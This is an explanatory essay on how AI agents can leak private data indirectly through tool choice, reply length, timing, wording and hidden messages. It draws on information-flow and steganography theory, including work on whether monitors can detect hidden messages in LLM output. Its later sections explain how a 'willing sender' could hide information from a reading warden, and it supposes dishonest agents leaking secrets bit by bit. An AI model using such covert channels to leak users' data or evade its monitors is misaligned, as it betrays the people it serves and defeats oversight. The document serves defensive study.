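# Implicit flows and covert channels through which AI agents can leak information

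## Indirect leakage from AI agents and the terms used for it

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calls outside software such as a search engine or an email program, and acts on the results. To be useful, it usually needs private material such as calendars, medical records, and passwords. Indirect leakage happens when the agent's behaviour reveals some of that material even though none of its messages state it. Computer scientists have studied the same problem in ordinary programs since the early 1970s, and most of the vocabulary comes from that work. Language models make the problem harder because almost anything they produce can depend on any of the text in front of them.

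Suppose an AI assistant manages the email and calendar of a woman who has epilepsy. Her medical file is part of the text the model reads, and she has told the assistant not to reveal the diagnosis to anyone. A colleague organising a weekend office trip writes to the assistant to make arrangements.

The assistant could reveal the diagnosis through the tools it calls, for example by looking up train times on a travel site and never opening the car-hire page. It could also do so by answering no when the colleague asks whether she has asthma, but saying it cannot discuss her health when the colleague asks about epilepsy. The length of its replies could reveal the diagnosis if a question about hiking gets one line and a question about go-karting gets three careful paragraphs. Its wording could too, if a plan for the evening noticeably avoids the club with the strobe lights. If the assistant consults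 the medical file before it answers, the reply comes two seconds later than usual, after an extra burst of encrypted traffic that someone on the same network can count.

No single clue here proves much, since plenty of people prefer trains. But the colleague can ask again, and clues add up.

Researchers have measured several of these effects. Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, showed that a website can infer what an agent's user wants to know from which of its pages the agent opens, even when no request contains sensitive text. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word, told them not to hint at it, and asked for a short story. Although the word never appeared, a second model that saw two stories and had to match the word to the right one succeeded up to 79% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Short jokes leaked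 nothing, apparently because several of the models told the same stock jokes whatever the secret was, so the leak seems to require that the model have some choice in what it writes. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, trained a classifier to infer facts in a user's stored memories, including health conditions, from a model's routine replies. The classifier performed well above chance but was far from reliable.

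### How an agent works, and who can see what

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop in which an agent works. The application first assembles a conversation history containing the developer's instructions, the user's request and a description of the available tools. This history is the model's context, which is all the text the model has when it produces its next output. The model then generates either a reply in plain language or a tool call, which names a tool and supplies its arguments. The application, not the model, decides whether to run the tool and runs it. It then appends the result to the history and passes the whole history back to the model, which picks the next step. The loop ends when the model writes a final reply.

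In this basic design, anything that enters the history stays there. An assistant that reads the medical file at step two still has the diagnosis in its context at step nine, when it chooses a restaurant.

Different observers see different parts of an agent's activity. The user sees the final reply and sometimes a log of the model's reasoning. An outside recipient sees only the messages addressed to them, but can write back and ask for more. A tool provider sees the arguments, order and times of the calls to its own service. The attacker in Liang and colleagues' experiments had only this view and could not see traffic to other sites. Someone watching the network sees the size, timing and often the destination of traffic, but encryption hides the contents. Costa and colleagues assume that an adversary cannot read what passes between the application and the model but may observe tool calls and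 their effects. Even an innocent web search can show up in a site's visitor statistics.

When several agents share a job, each also sees what the others send it. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) lists seven places where such a system exposes data: final outputs, messages between agents, arguments to tools, results from tools, shared memory, logs, and files the system produces. In one healthcare workflow, a scheduling agent sent the user an appointment confirmation that leaked nothing, but its message to a second agent contained the patient's complete medical record. Across the paper's test scenarios, messages between agents exposed data they should not have in 68.8% of runs, and final outputs did so in 27.2%. The first figure needs care because the benchmark counts any unnecessary sharing as a leak, even sharing with an agent inside the same system whose messages no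 outsider reads. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) uses the same seven channels and notes that an agent rephrases a task when delegating it, so a filter that searches for the exact secret may find nothing.

Whether an agent leaks information therefore depends on who is observing it. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) made this point about programs in general in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, writing that a system protects confidential information only relative to some model of what attackers can observe. An assistant might hide the epilepsy from the colleague but still reveal it to the internet provider.

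### Lampson's confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Butler Lampson (1973) asked how to run an untrusted program on private data. A customer gives data to a service, which is a program owned by someone else, and wants to be sure that the service cannot pass the data to that owner. Lampson noted that a leak, unlike a wrong answer, generally leaves the customer no evidence.

Some routes are easy to spot, such as a file in the owner's directory or a message to another of the owner's programs. Even if the customer blocks these, the service can still leak data through the bill. The owner must receive a copy to collect payment, and the service calculates the amount. If nobody would question a difference of a few dollars, the service can vary the exact amount according to the data. A bill that could plausibly take any of 1,024 values can identify one diagnosis from a list of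 a thousand. Lampson thought that a restricted format for bills would cut the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", and that eliminating it would take much more.

Lampson's remedy was to let the customer determine the bill. The owner publishes prices, the customer computes the amount, and the service accepts or declines the job, much as in an industrial purchase order. He called this masking and extended it to subtler paths. For example, a service can vary how heavily it loads the machine, and another program can notice the slowdown. To mask this, the operating system would have to force the load to match the customer's specification, perhaps with delays or pointless disk accesses. If that takes too many resources, the customer can accept some leakage and limit its rate.

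In the running example, the woman is the customer and the assistant is the service. Anyone who reads what the assistant sends out plays the owner's part, and the assistant can leak information to that reader without being loyal to them. Masking works poorly here because the woman cannot dictate the assistant's emails in advance, and if she could, she would hardly need the assistant. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) describes a customer in this position, who can check that a bill looks roughly plausible but cannot recompute it. She can only cap the leak at the channel's capacity times the number of messages, and strategic agents might use even a small capacity to leak the most damaging fact.

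### Five kinds of leakage

Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, separated explicit from implicit flows. In an explicit flow the program copies secret data, whole or transformed, into an output. An email that contains a French translation of the medical file is an explicit flow. In an implicit flow the secret affects which action occurs, and the action reveals something about the secret although nothing copies it. Their example is a two-step program in which x is secret and equals 0 or 1:

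`y := 1; if x = 0 then y := 0`

If x is 0, the second step sets y to 0. If x is 1, the program skips that step and y stays at 1. Either way, y ends up equal to x, although no instruction copies x into y. Skipping the step reveals as much as executing it, and the assistant can leak information in the same way by not opening the car-hire page. Noninterference, the property that changing a secret changes nothing an unauthorised observer can see, would rule out both kinds of flow.

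Explicit and implicit flow describe how a secret gets into an output. The remaining terms depend on whether there is a willing sender and whether the path was meant for communication. A side channel has no willing sender, and the secret leaks through a by-product of the system's operation, such as the extra burst of packets. In a covert channel, a willing sender uses a path that nobody meant for messages, such as Lampson's machine load. In steganography, a willing sender uses a path meant for communication, but hides the message inside an ordinary one so that an observer does not suspect it exists. In Simmons's classic example, two prisoners exchange letters that pass through a warden.

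The remaining combination, in which there is no willing sender but the path is one that people do use for communication, has no settled name. Much of what language models leak is of this kind, including the stories that Holtzman and West collected. Holtzman and West call this leakage "involuntary", while Fairoze and colleagues call it "inadvertent".

A sender counts as "willing" if something selects its output because a receiver can decode it. This need not imply anything about a model's inner life. The selection could come from the model's training or from a prompt injection, in which the agent follows instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page or email. The distinction between a willing sender and a side channel matters for defence because a willing sender can look for another path when one is closed, which does not happen with a side channel.

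Authors define these terms differently, and "covert channel" causes the most confusion. Lampson used it for channels "not intended for information transfer at all", so he classed a service's bill to its customer as a legitimate channel and kept shared storage as a separate class. Schroeder de Witt treats the same bill as a covert channel. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993), a US government manual, uses a broader official definition, which covers any channel that a process can use to transfer information against the security policy. It divides covert channels into storage and timing channels. The *covert channel* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, requires two cooperating entities.

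Sabelfeld and Myers list implicit flows as one category of covert channel, whereas Denning and Denning had treated the two as separate. *Mice and Covert Channels* (2019) also counts steganography as a covert channel. Liang and colleagues use the term "behavioral covert channel" although their agents did not intend to inform anyone. If a covert channel requires a willing sender, they found an implicit flow that a website operator exploits. Because these definitions differ, comparing results across these works requires checking which one each uses.

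| Where the secret shows | Who can observe it | Willing sender needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tool or web page | Tool provider, website | No |
| Refusal to answer | Anyone who can question the agent | No |
| Length of a reply | Recipient; network observer, from packet sizes | No |
| Choice of words or topic | Recipient, another agent | No |
| Timing of traffic | Network observer, tool provider | No |
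| Needless detail in a message to another agent | That agent, anyone who reads the logs | No |
| Amount of a bill | Owner of the service | Yes, if the service picks the figure to inform the owner |
| Message hidden in ordinary text | A recipient who knows how to read it | Yes |

### Bits and mutual information

To compare such leaks, researchers count bits. One bit is what an observer learns from the result of a fair coin flip. To pick one option out of n equally likely ones takes log₂ n bits, so Lampson's 1,024 possible bills give 10. When the options are not equally likely, the average is the entropy, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the probability that the secret X has the value x. Mutual information is the drop in that uncertainty once the observer has seen some output Y:

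I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains after seeing Y.

Suppose an assistant privately flips a fair coin and then opens one of two web pages. If it always opens the first page on heads and the second on tails, the website gets 1 bit of information about the coin. If its choice doesn't depend on the coin, the website gets 0 bits. If the page matches the coin nine times in ten, the mutual information is about 0.53 bits. It is the same if the page matches only one time in ten, because an observer who knows the pattern can reverse the guess. Something similar happened when Holtzman and West told models to avoid every theme connected with the secret word. With GPT-5.4, the guesser then chose the right story only 8.8% of the time. The model avoided the word's themes so strongly that a reader who knew of the instruction could have picked the other story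 instead.

Channel capacity is the most information a channel can carry per use, and actual leaks usually fall short of it. Liang and colleagues tested six kinds of signal in a task with four candidate topics, where identifying the topic reveals at most 2 bits. When the agent's choice of page was the signal, they recovered the right topic in 93.8% of the trials that produced a signal. When they used the timing of requests, network delays added noise and accuracy fell to 58.6%, compared with 25% for guessing. If the topics are equally likely and errors are spread evenly over the three wrong ones, page choice leaks roughly 1.6 bits and timing 0.4, although the two channels have the same nominal capacity.

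Mutual information is an average, so it can understate how much a leak reveals about a rare secret. If one person in a hundred has a particular diagnosis, the entropy of whether someone has it is only 0.08 bits, and even a perfect leak can't have higher mutual information than that. But when the person has the diagnosis, a perfect leak takes the observer from 1% suspicion to certainty, a gain of 6.6 bits.

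## What information-flow theory proves about indirect leakage

Information-flow theory originally aimed to show in advance that a program has no leaks, which is more ambitious than counting the bits that a known leak reveals. This largely worked for ordinary programs. It works less well for language models, mainly because nobody can analyze a model's decisions the way a compiler analyzes code.

### Denning's lattice of labels

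Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, gave every piece of data a label and wrote A → B when information labelled A may flow into a place labelled B. She argued that any sensible version of this relation must be transitive, because if a program may copy a into b and then b into c, forbidding a direct copy from a to c achieves nothing. Any two labels also need a join, written A ⊔ B, the lowest label that both may flow into. Anything computed from data labelled A and data labelled B gets this label. If the set of labels is also finite and has a lowest label, suitable for constants, the labels form a lattice.

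Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, use a small lattice that suits agents. It has two marks, S for secret and U for untrusted. A label is a set of marks, information may flow from a smaller set to a larger one that contains it, and the join is the union. For the woman with epilepsy and her assistant, the four labels might look like this:

| | Trusted source | Untrusted source |
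|---|---|---|
| **Public** | { }: the office address | {U}: the colleague's email |
| **Secret** | {S}: the medical file | {S, U}: a draft based on the file and the email |

Information may move only right or down in this table. The labels {S} and {U} are unordered, so neither may flow into the other. A message to the colleague must have a label without S. A payment must have a label without U, since otherwise a prompt injection in the email could trigger it. Trusted data may flow into an untrusted place, but not the reverse, because mixing in a doubtful source can only make a document less reliable.

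Labels make copying easy to control. If a program computes z from x and y, z gets the join of their labels, and a check at the exit can block z from going anywhere that label forbids. Denning thought the main difficulty was flows that come from instructions the program never executes.

### Fenton's example and the branch that does not run

Consider the statement

`if a = 0 then b := c`

Data moves from c to b only when a is 0. But someone who knows b's earlier value and sees that it hasn't changed has evidence that a was not 0, so information about a reaches b whether or not the data moves.

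In the early 1970s, J. S. Fenton designed an abstract label-carrying computer that handled most such cases by also labeling the program's current position. When the program enters a branch, the machine joins the condition's label to the position label, and it restores the old position label when the program leaves. Anything written inside the branch also receives the position label. If the assistant's software contained the line "if the file lists epilepsy, book a train", the booking would be marked S even though it contains no word of the file.

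Fenton also found a case that this method misses. In Denning's version, a is a secret that is either true or false, and the monitor updates the labels of b and c as the program runs:

`b := false; c := false`

`if not a then c := true`

`if not c then b := true`

| Step | Run in which a is true | Run in which a is false |
|---|---|---|
| Start | b and c are false and public | b and c are false and public |
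| First `if` | Assignment skipped; c stays false and public | Assignment runs; c becomes true and secret |
| Second `if` | Assignment runs; b becomes true, and stays public because c is public | Assignment skipped; b stays false and public |
| End | b is true and public | b is false and public |

In both runs b ends up equal to a, and in both the monitor has it down as public.

The monitor handled every executed step correctly. When a is true, the value of c is evidence about a, because c would otherwise have changed. But no instruction wrote to c, so the monitor did not mark it and treated the second test as a test of public data. When a is false, the monitor does mark c, but the program skips the one line that would have passed the mark on to b. To catch the leak, the monitor would have to account for what the program would have done if a had had the other value.

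One remedy is to fix the label of c in advance. If c is permanently public, the machine blocks writes to it inside a secret branch, so c stays false in both runs and b reveals nothing. Fenton proved that this works in general. Alternatively, the compiler can analyze both branches and add an instruction that raises the label of c after the first `if`, whether or not the assignment ran. Denning and Denning's certification method checks the whole program text before anything runs, which also prevents leaks through the log of blocked operations. Denning pointed out that a program holding a secret number x can deliberately commit x violations, which the program's owner can then count in the log.

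The compiler-based remedies need the code of the branch not taken. That code exists for the ordinary software around an agent, but not for the model's choice of tool, because the alternative there is whatever the model would have produced from a different context. To be safe, a label tracker has to treat each call to the model as a single operation that depends on everything in the context, and give the output the join of all the labels there. This closes the leak, but it also means that once the assistant has read the medical file, everything it writes is treated as secret. The old mistake is also easy to repeat in the ordinary code. Half a century after Fenton described his leak, Garby and colleagues found it in the interpreter of CaMeL, a leading defence for agents.

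### Noninterference

All this concerns mechanisms. The usual statement of what they are supposed to achieve comes from Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*. One group of users does not interfere with another if what the first group does has no effect on what the second group can see. Formally, a system receives a sequence w of commands, each from some user. Write wᵤ for what user u sees after the sequence w, and p(w) for the same sequence with every command from group G deleted. Then G does not interfere with group G′ if

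wᵤ = p(w)ᵤ for every sequence w and every user u in G′.

Suppose a file does not exist at the start, and the commands that create, change or delete it do not interfere with u. Then whenever u asks for the file, the system will answer that it does not exist, even if someone created it an hour ago.

For a program with inputs and outputs, the definition compares two runs. If their starting data differ only in the secrets, their public outputs must be the same. If the assistant handled the colleague's email twice, once with epilepsy in the medical file and once without, the colleague would have to receive the same thing both times. The requirement applies however a difference arises, so it covers tool choice, refusals, length and wording.

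Noninterference depends on what counts as visible to a user. Goguen and Meseguer represent everything the system shows a user with an output function. If that function omits the time at which a reply arrives, a proof of noninterference doesn't rule out leaks through timing. They also exclude what a user learns outside the system and what a user can infer by combining facts they are allowed to have.

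Language models add a complication because they normally choose their words at random from a probability distribution, so two runs on the same medical file already differ. Probabilistic noninterference therefore compares distributions. For any two values h and h′ of the secret, and any output o, it requires

P(o | h) = P(o | h′)

with the public inputs held fixed. In terms of bits, the output then has zero mutual information with the secret, however likely the observer thought each value was beforehand. One suspicious reply cannot refute this property and one innocent pair of replies cannot establish it. An experimenter needs many samples, and a small difference takes a great many to detect.

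### What happens when a program never finishes

Most tools prove a weaker property, termination-insensitive noninterference, in which the secret may affect whether the program finishes but nothing else. Tool builders accept this because showing that every loop ends is hard, and banning loops that depend on secrets would rule out too many useful programs. The weaker property also allows one fix for Fenton's leak, in which the monitor stops the program as soon as it tries to write public data inside a branch that depends on a secret, because whether the program is stopped then depends on the secret.

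Allowing a program to leak information through whether it terminates can reveal more than one bit per run if the program produces output as it runs, as Askarov, Hunt and colleagues (2008) showed in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit*. Researchers had previously said that one bit was the limit. The paper's example program counts up from zero, printing each number and then entering an endless loop if that number equals the secret, so the last number printed is the secret. The rules used by Jif, FlowCaml and the SPARK Examiner, three tools built on Denning's ideas, all accept this program.

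Askarov and colleagues also proved that an attacker can do no better than such a brute-force count. A program with this property cannot reliably reveal an N-bit secret in time polynomial in N, so a 128-bit encryption key is safe in practice. However, the program can leak a four-digit PIN in at most 10,000 lines of output. Many of the secrets an agent handles, such as whether someone has a certain diagnosis, are even smaller, so the property gives them almost no protection.

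Garby and colleagues needed a definition for agents that allows for both randomness and runs that never finish. They first tried comparing only the runs that finish, which turned out to be wrong. Under their final definition, an agent passes if finishing some of the unfinished runs could make the distributions of outcomes with and without the secret equal. Suppose that with epilepsy in the file, the assistant books a train in 50% of runs, hires a car in 30% and never finishes in 20%, and that without it the figures are 40%, 40% and 20%. Both distributions could become one with at least 50% trains and 40% cars, because those add up to only 90%. The assistant therefore passes, even though a train booking is weak evidence of epilepsy.

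Garby and colleagues proved a limit on this leak for LLMbda, their small programming language for agents. The statistical distance between the two distributions, which is half the sum of the differences in probability, is at most the average chance of not finishing. Here the distance is 0.1 and the limit is 0.2. For an agent that always finishes, the limit is zero and the definition becomes exact probabilistic noninterference.

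### Explicit secrecy and deliberate release

Much working security software aims lower. Taint trackers, which come built into the languages Perl and Ruby, follow secret data as a program copies and transforms it, and ignore branching. Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues, in *Explicit Secrecy*, worked out what such a tool can guarantee. Take a run of the program, keep the steps that changed or printed data, and throw away the tests that selected those steps. If what remains can't reveal a secret, for any run, then the program has explicit secrecy. This program passes:

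`if h = 0 then l := 1 else l := 2; print l`

Each run reduces to setting l to a constant and printing it. Yet anyone who sees the output learns whether h is 0.

For most practical purposes, explicit secrecy is noninterference with implicit flows left out, but strictly neither property implies the other. For example, the program `if h = 0 then print h else print 0` always prints 0, so it reveals nothing and satisfies noninterference. It fails explicit secrecy because one of its runs copies h to the output.

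An assistant that satisfies explicit secrecy could not email anyone a translation of the medical file, but it could still avoid the car-hire page because of the file's contents. FIDES, Costa and colleagues' label-tracking system, makes a similar trade-off by not tracking secrets through data-dependent control flow.

Schoepe and colleagues leave the line between data and control to the designer. Their property is empty if everything counts as control, and it becomes a form of noninterference if everything counts as data. There is no obvious place to draw that line inside a language model, because the same sentence in its context can both be copied into a reply and steer the next action.

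Noninterference has the opposite problem of forbidding too much. *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) gives two examples. A password checker that rejects a wrong guess reveals that the guess is not the password, and an election has to publish a tally that depends on every secret ballot. The woman's assistant has the same problem, since it can hardly arrange her journey without telling the colleague something that her epilepsy influenced. Useful programs therefore need declassification, the deliberate and permitted release of some secret information.

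*Declassification* (Sabelfeld and Sands, 2007) sorts such releases by what information is released, who releases it, where in the system this happens, and when. The woman might let the assistant reveal that she prefers trains, provided she approves the message herself, it goes out through the calendar program, and nothing goes out before she has agreed to the trip. Sabelfeld and Sands worry mainly that an attacker will use a permitted release to extract more than anyone intended. A colleague allowed to ask about trains might also ask about bicycles, ladders and swimming, and each answer might be harmless alone.

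Schoepe and colleagues handle this by requiring that an observer's knowledge grow only at marked points of release. In their example, a web server logs requests, some of which contain passwords. It may remove the password from a request, declassify the result and log it, but logging the original request violates the requirement. The method works because software can reliably remove a password, whereas nobody knows how to remove the influence of a diagnosis from a travel plan as cleanly.

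### Two ways to measure a leak

When some leakage is unavoidable, designers have to decide how much to tolerate. The standard measure of leakage is the mutual information between the secret and the program's output. If the program uses no randomness and has no input besides the secret, this equals the entropy of the output. Researchers call the measure Shannon leakage because it uses Claude Shannon's definition of entropy.

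Smith objected that it can badly misjudge the chance that an attacker guesses the secret in one try. He proposed starting from that chance directly. The vulnerability V(X) of a secret X is the probability of its most likely value, and V(X|Y) is the average chance of a correct guess after seeing the output Y. The leak in bits is then

log₂ V(X|Y) − log₂ V(X)

Each bit of min-entropy leakage doubles the attacker's chance of guessing the secret correctly. When the program is deterministic and all secrets are equally likely, the leakage is log₂ of the number of possible outputs.

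Smith compared two programs that the measures rank in opposite order. The first prints the whole secret if its last three binary digits are zero, and prints 1 otherwise. The second always prints a fixed number of the last digits. For a random 64-bit secret, his formulas give:

| Program | Shannon leakage | Min-entropy leakage | Chance of guessing the secret afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prints everything one time in eight | 8.2 bits | 61 bits | About 1 in 8 |
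| Always prints the last nine digits | 9 bits | 9 bits | 1 in 2⁵⁵ |

By Shannon's measure, the second program leaks slightly more. But the first reveals the entire secret one time in eight, while the second leaves it practically impossible to guess. Shannon leakage averages the rare runs that reveal everything with the many that reveal little. An agent that usually behaves perfectly but occasionally pastes a password into an email resembles the first program.

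Min-entropy can mislead too. Take a random four-digit PIN and a check that answers yes or no to one guess. A yes has probability 1 in 10,000 and would reveal all 13.3 bits of the PIN. A no, which is nearly certain, rules out a single candidate. The Shannon leakage is

−0.0001 log₂ 0.0001 − 0.9999 log₂ 0.9999 ≈ 0.0015 bits

The check has two possible outputs, though, so its min-entropy leakage is 1 bit, nearly 700 times as much. Both figures are correct. Before the check, an attacker who must name the PIN succeeds 1 time in 10,000. The check doubles that chance to a still tiny 2 in 10,000, because the attacker succeeds either when the answer is yes or by guessing correctly among the remaining 9,999 PINs.

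If the attacker can ask whether the PIN is greater than 4,999, that question also has two answers and a min-entropy leakage of 1 bit. But 14 such comparisons are enough to find any PIN, while guessing single values can take 9,999 questions. Shannon leakage distinguishes the two kinds of question, giving 1 bit for the comparison and 0.0015 bits for the guess. Smith raised this concern about his own measure, and *Quantitative Information Flow Under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* notes that researchers have argued about the two measures for years. It seems wise to compute both for agents, since some observers get only one answer and others can keep asking. The colleague who asks "Is it epilepsy?" is guessing a single value, but could halve the list by asking "Is it neurological?"

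### How much a sequence of tool calls can carry

Nobody can write down the probabilities needed to calculate exactly how much a real agent leaks, but counting the possible outputs is enough to set an upper limit.

Suppose an agent takes 5 steps and can pick any of 8 tools at each one. It can produce 8⁵ = 32,768 different sequences, so the sequence can carry at most log₂ 32,768 = 15 bits, regardless of the model's internals or any code a sender and receiver have agreed on. The limit holds for both measures, so seeing the sequence can't multiply an observer's chance of guessing a secret by more than 32,768.

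Fifteen bits is enough to encode a four-digit PIN, or to identify one diagnosis out of a thousand with 5 bits to spare. Leaking a 128-bit key would take nine such tasks. Most agents will leak much less than the limit, because the task determines most of their choices. If only two tools make sense at each step, an agent can leak at most 5 bits without looking abnormal.

This limit applies only to the behavior included in the count. If the agent can also stop early, there are 37,449 possible sequences, which raises the limit only slightly, to 15.2 bits. The arguments passed in each call can leak far more. A single search query of 20 freely chosen letters could carry 94 bits, and the timing of the calls adds more. Trials that cap what an agent may send use the same arithmetic, so their limits are reliable only to the extent that they account for everything an observer can see.

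### Finding covert channels and rating them

Richard Kemmerer's shared-resource matrix (1983) gave computer security engineers a systematic way to list possible covert channels. The matrix has a row for every attribute of a resource that several processes share, such as whether a file is locked or how full a disk is, and a column for every operation the system offers. The analyst marks which operations can read each attribute and which can change it. A row with both marks indicates a possible channel, because one process could change the attribute and another could read the change.

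The analyst then adds indirect readings, because if an operation reads attribute A and changes attribute B, anyone who can read B may learn something about A. Finally, the analyst checks whether each candidate channel would work in practice. For example, the sender and receiver must be able to coordinate, and for a timing channel the receiver must also have some kind of clock.

The method also works for the systems around an agent. For example, two agents that share a limited number of calls to the same service have a channel, because one can use up the calls and the other can detect that none are left. The method is much less informative about the model itself, because the model reads its whole context and can change any part of its output, so nearly every box gets marked.

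Analysts then estimated how fast each channel could carry data. The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985) classed more than 100 bits per second as high, because that was roughly the speed of older computer terminals, and less than 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings. It also recommended that a system be able to record the use of any channel faster than one bit every ten seconds.

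If the agent with 8 tools takes a minute to complete its five steps, the sequence carries at most 0.25 bits per second. Under these standards, that is fast enough to log but well within the acceptable range. At that rate, a 128-bit key could still leak in under nine minutes. The thresholds are reasonable for preventing the bulk copying of classified files, but much less so when the secret is a password or a diagnosis. A limit on the total number of bits a particular observer receives would suit agents better.

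### Leakage per query

Totals build up when an observer can keep asking. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, proposed a law for how quickly this happens. Let Z be what an attacker sees in one reply, T the thing the attacker wants to find out, and ε the chance of error that the attacker will accept. The number of queries N then obeys

N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I(Z;T)

Doubling the leak per query halves the number of queries needed, while greater certainty takes relatively few more. If the length of each reply from the assistant leaks 0.01 bits about whether the woman has epilepsy, reaching 99% certainty takes about 660 replies, compared with about 330 at 0.02 bits.

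The lower limit on the number of queries holds because N replies together can't leak more than N times the most that one reply can leak. Kaneko and Baldwin show that an attacker needs only about that many queries if they keep a running total of the evidence for and against, and stop when it passes a threshold.

The formula is better read as a scaling rule for weak signals, where evidence accumulates gradually. Most indirect leaks from agents are of this kind. The formula is wrong as a strict minimum on the number of queries. For example, a reply that reveals a coin flip outright leaks 1 bit, so one query is enough, but the formula gives ten for 99.9% certainty.

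Kaneko and Baldwin tested the rule on seven models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4. The attackers tried to extract hidden instructions, obtain harmful answers, or recover text the experimenters had trained a model to forget. When attackers saw only the answers, they needed about a thousand queries. Showing them the probabilities the model assigned to its words cut this to about a hundred, and showing them its written reasoning cut it to a few dozen.

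If N is inversely proportional to the leak, a plot of the two on logarithmic scales should have a slope of −1. For attacks that adapted each query to earlier replies, the seven models' average slopes were between −1.03 and −0.97. The paper reports that none differed significantly from −1, although its figures for DeepSeek-R1 include a p-value of 0.039, below the usual cut-off of 0.05. Even a slope of −1.03 is close enough to −1 for any practical use. The bits in this experiment measure how much a reply revealed about whether the attack had succeeded, not how much of the hidden text it revealed.

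Attacks that only rephrased a fixed request did not follow the rule, with slopes from −0.32 to 0.26. These attackers made no use of the extra information in the replies. An observer who can only watch, such as someone counting packets on a network, can still combine information from many replies, so these results are not reassuring about such observers.

Kaneko and Baldwin also varied how randomly the models chose words. With less randomness, each reply leaked less and the attacks needed more queries, in about the same proportion as before. This fits Holtzman and West's result with short jokes.

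## What steganography theory proves about hidden messages and monitors

Counting bits shows how much hidden information an agent's messages could carry, but not whether they carry any. To find that out, someone has to read the messages, and a sender who wants to hide information will try to make them look ordinary. Researchers in steganography have studied this problem since the 1980s. They have proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, a reader who sees every message may still be unable to tell whether any of them hides something. It is less clear how far this applies to language models, because the proofs assume a known pattern of ordinary messages to compare with.

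### The prisoners' problem

In the prisoners' problem, which Gustavus Simmons published in 1984, two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape. The warden lets them write to each other, but only if he can read every letter and the contents look innocent. He also hopes to fool one of them with a forgery, so they need a way to check that a letter is genuine. They accept his terms and look for a way to hide their planning in letters he will approve. A passive warden only reads the letters, while an active one may also change them.

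The problem came out of arms control. Simmons (1985) explains in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* that designers of systems for verifying a nuclear test ban wanted messages that the host of the communication channel could read but not forge. Each message carried agreed data and authenticating bits, which proved it was genuine. Simmons showed that the sender and receiver could secretly use some of the authenticating bits for a hidden message instead of authentication. With 16 authenticating bits, hiding 8 bits would raise a forger's chance of success from about 1 in 65,000 to 1 in 256 and leave the agreed data unchanged.

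The host decrypts each message and confirms that it contains exactly what he expected. This check always succeeds because the hidden bits are not in the decrypted message. Simmons called the channel subliminal and showed that detecting it could be as hard as breaking the cipher. He then found that some digital signature schemes could carry as much hidden data as open data. Another cryptographer broke one of his two example schemes within a week of the conference, but the general idea still held.

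### Two definitions of security

A letter should make the warden suspicious only if an honest prisoner would have been less likely to write it. Definitions of secure steganography therefore compare two probability distributions, P₀ for honest messages and P₁ for messages that hide something. In 1998 Christian Cachin proposed measuring the difference between them by relative entropy. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, write his condition as

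D(P₁‖P₀) ≤ ε

where D(P₁‖P₀) is the sum of P₁(z) log₂ [P₁(z)/P₀(z)] over all possible messages z. If ε is 0, the two distributions are identical and the system is perfectly secure. No statistical test can then do better than guessing, however much computing power the warden has.

Suppose an honest assistant confirms appointments with a short reply two-thirds of the time and a long one otherwise. A dishonest assistant leaks a secret bit by sending a short reply for 0 and a long one for 1. If the bit is equally likely to be either, half of the dishonest assistant's replies are short, and the relative entropy of its reply distribution with respect to the honest one is about 0.085 bits. A warden who sees one reply, and who thinks the two assistants equally likely, can identify the right one 58% of the time. After 100 replies, each carrying an independent secret bit, the warden can do so about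 96% of the time, so a small difference per message doesn't protect a sender who writes often.

Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002), in *Provably Secure Steganography*, replaced Cachin's all-powerful warden with one who has limited computing time. In their game, the warden first collects as many honest messages as he likes. He then chooses texts for the sender to hide and receives messages in return. These either contain the texts he chose or are ordinary messages of the same length, and he has to say which. His advantage is

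|Pr(he answers "hidden" when something is hidden) − Pr(he answers "hidden" when nothing is)|

A system is secure if no warden limited to a given amount of time and number of queries has an advantage above ε. The test is demanding because the warden chooses the hidden text and must still be unable to detect it. Hopper and colleagues also timestamp every bit, so their definition covers when a message is sent as well as what it contains.

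### What the existence theorems assume

Hopper and colleagues proved that such systems exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography already assumes that these functions exist. The theorem covers any kind of communication with enough randomness, meaning that every possible next block of messages has a probability below one half, whatever came before. A block can span several emails, so even a rather predictable correspondent may qualify, though an agent that is only allowed to answer "confirmed" does not.

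The sender must also be able to sample honest messages repeatedly from the same point in the conversation. Hopper and colleagues called this the weakest point of their constructions, because a human asked for several independent versions of the same letter may not produce them. A program that runs a language model can do this much more easily, since it can generate any number of continuations of the same text. It is less clear whether the model itself can do so while writing a single reply.

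Some assumption about honest messages is unavoidable. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) gives perfectly secure systems for sources with finite memory and proves that steganography faces basic computational limits when nothing is known about the source.

Most results also assume that the sender and receiver share a secret key. In *Public-Key Steganography with Active Attacks*, Backes and Cachin define security against wardens who interfere with messages when the sender has only the receiver's public key. They show that any system meeting this definition is also a secure public-key encryption system, so doing without a shared secret still requires public-key cryptography.

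All these theorems are about programs that somebody could write. They don't show that a real model has found such a scheme, that two models share a key, or that ordinary training would produce either. Anwar and colleagues describe current models' abilities as nascent, and had to simulate hidden reasoning for their experiments. The theorems matter to a defender mainly because they show that a detector that only compares messages with honest ones can't be guaranteed to catch every sender.

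### When there is no honest distribution to compare with

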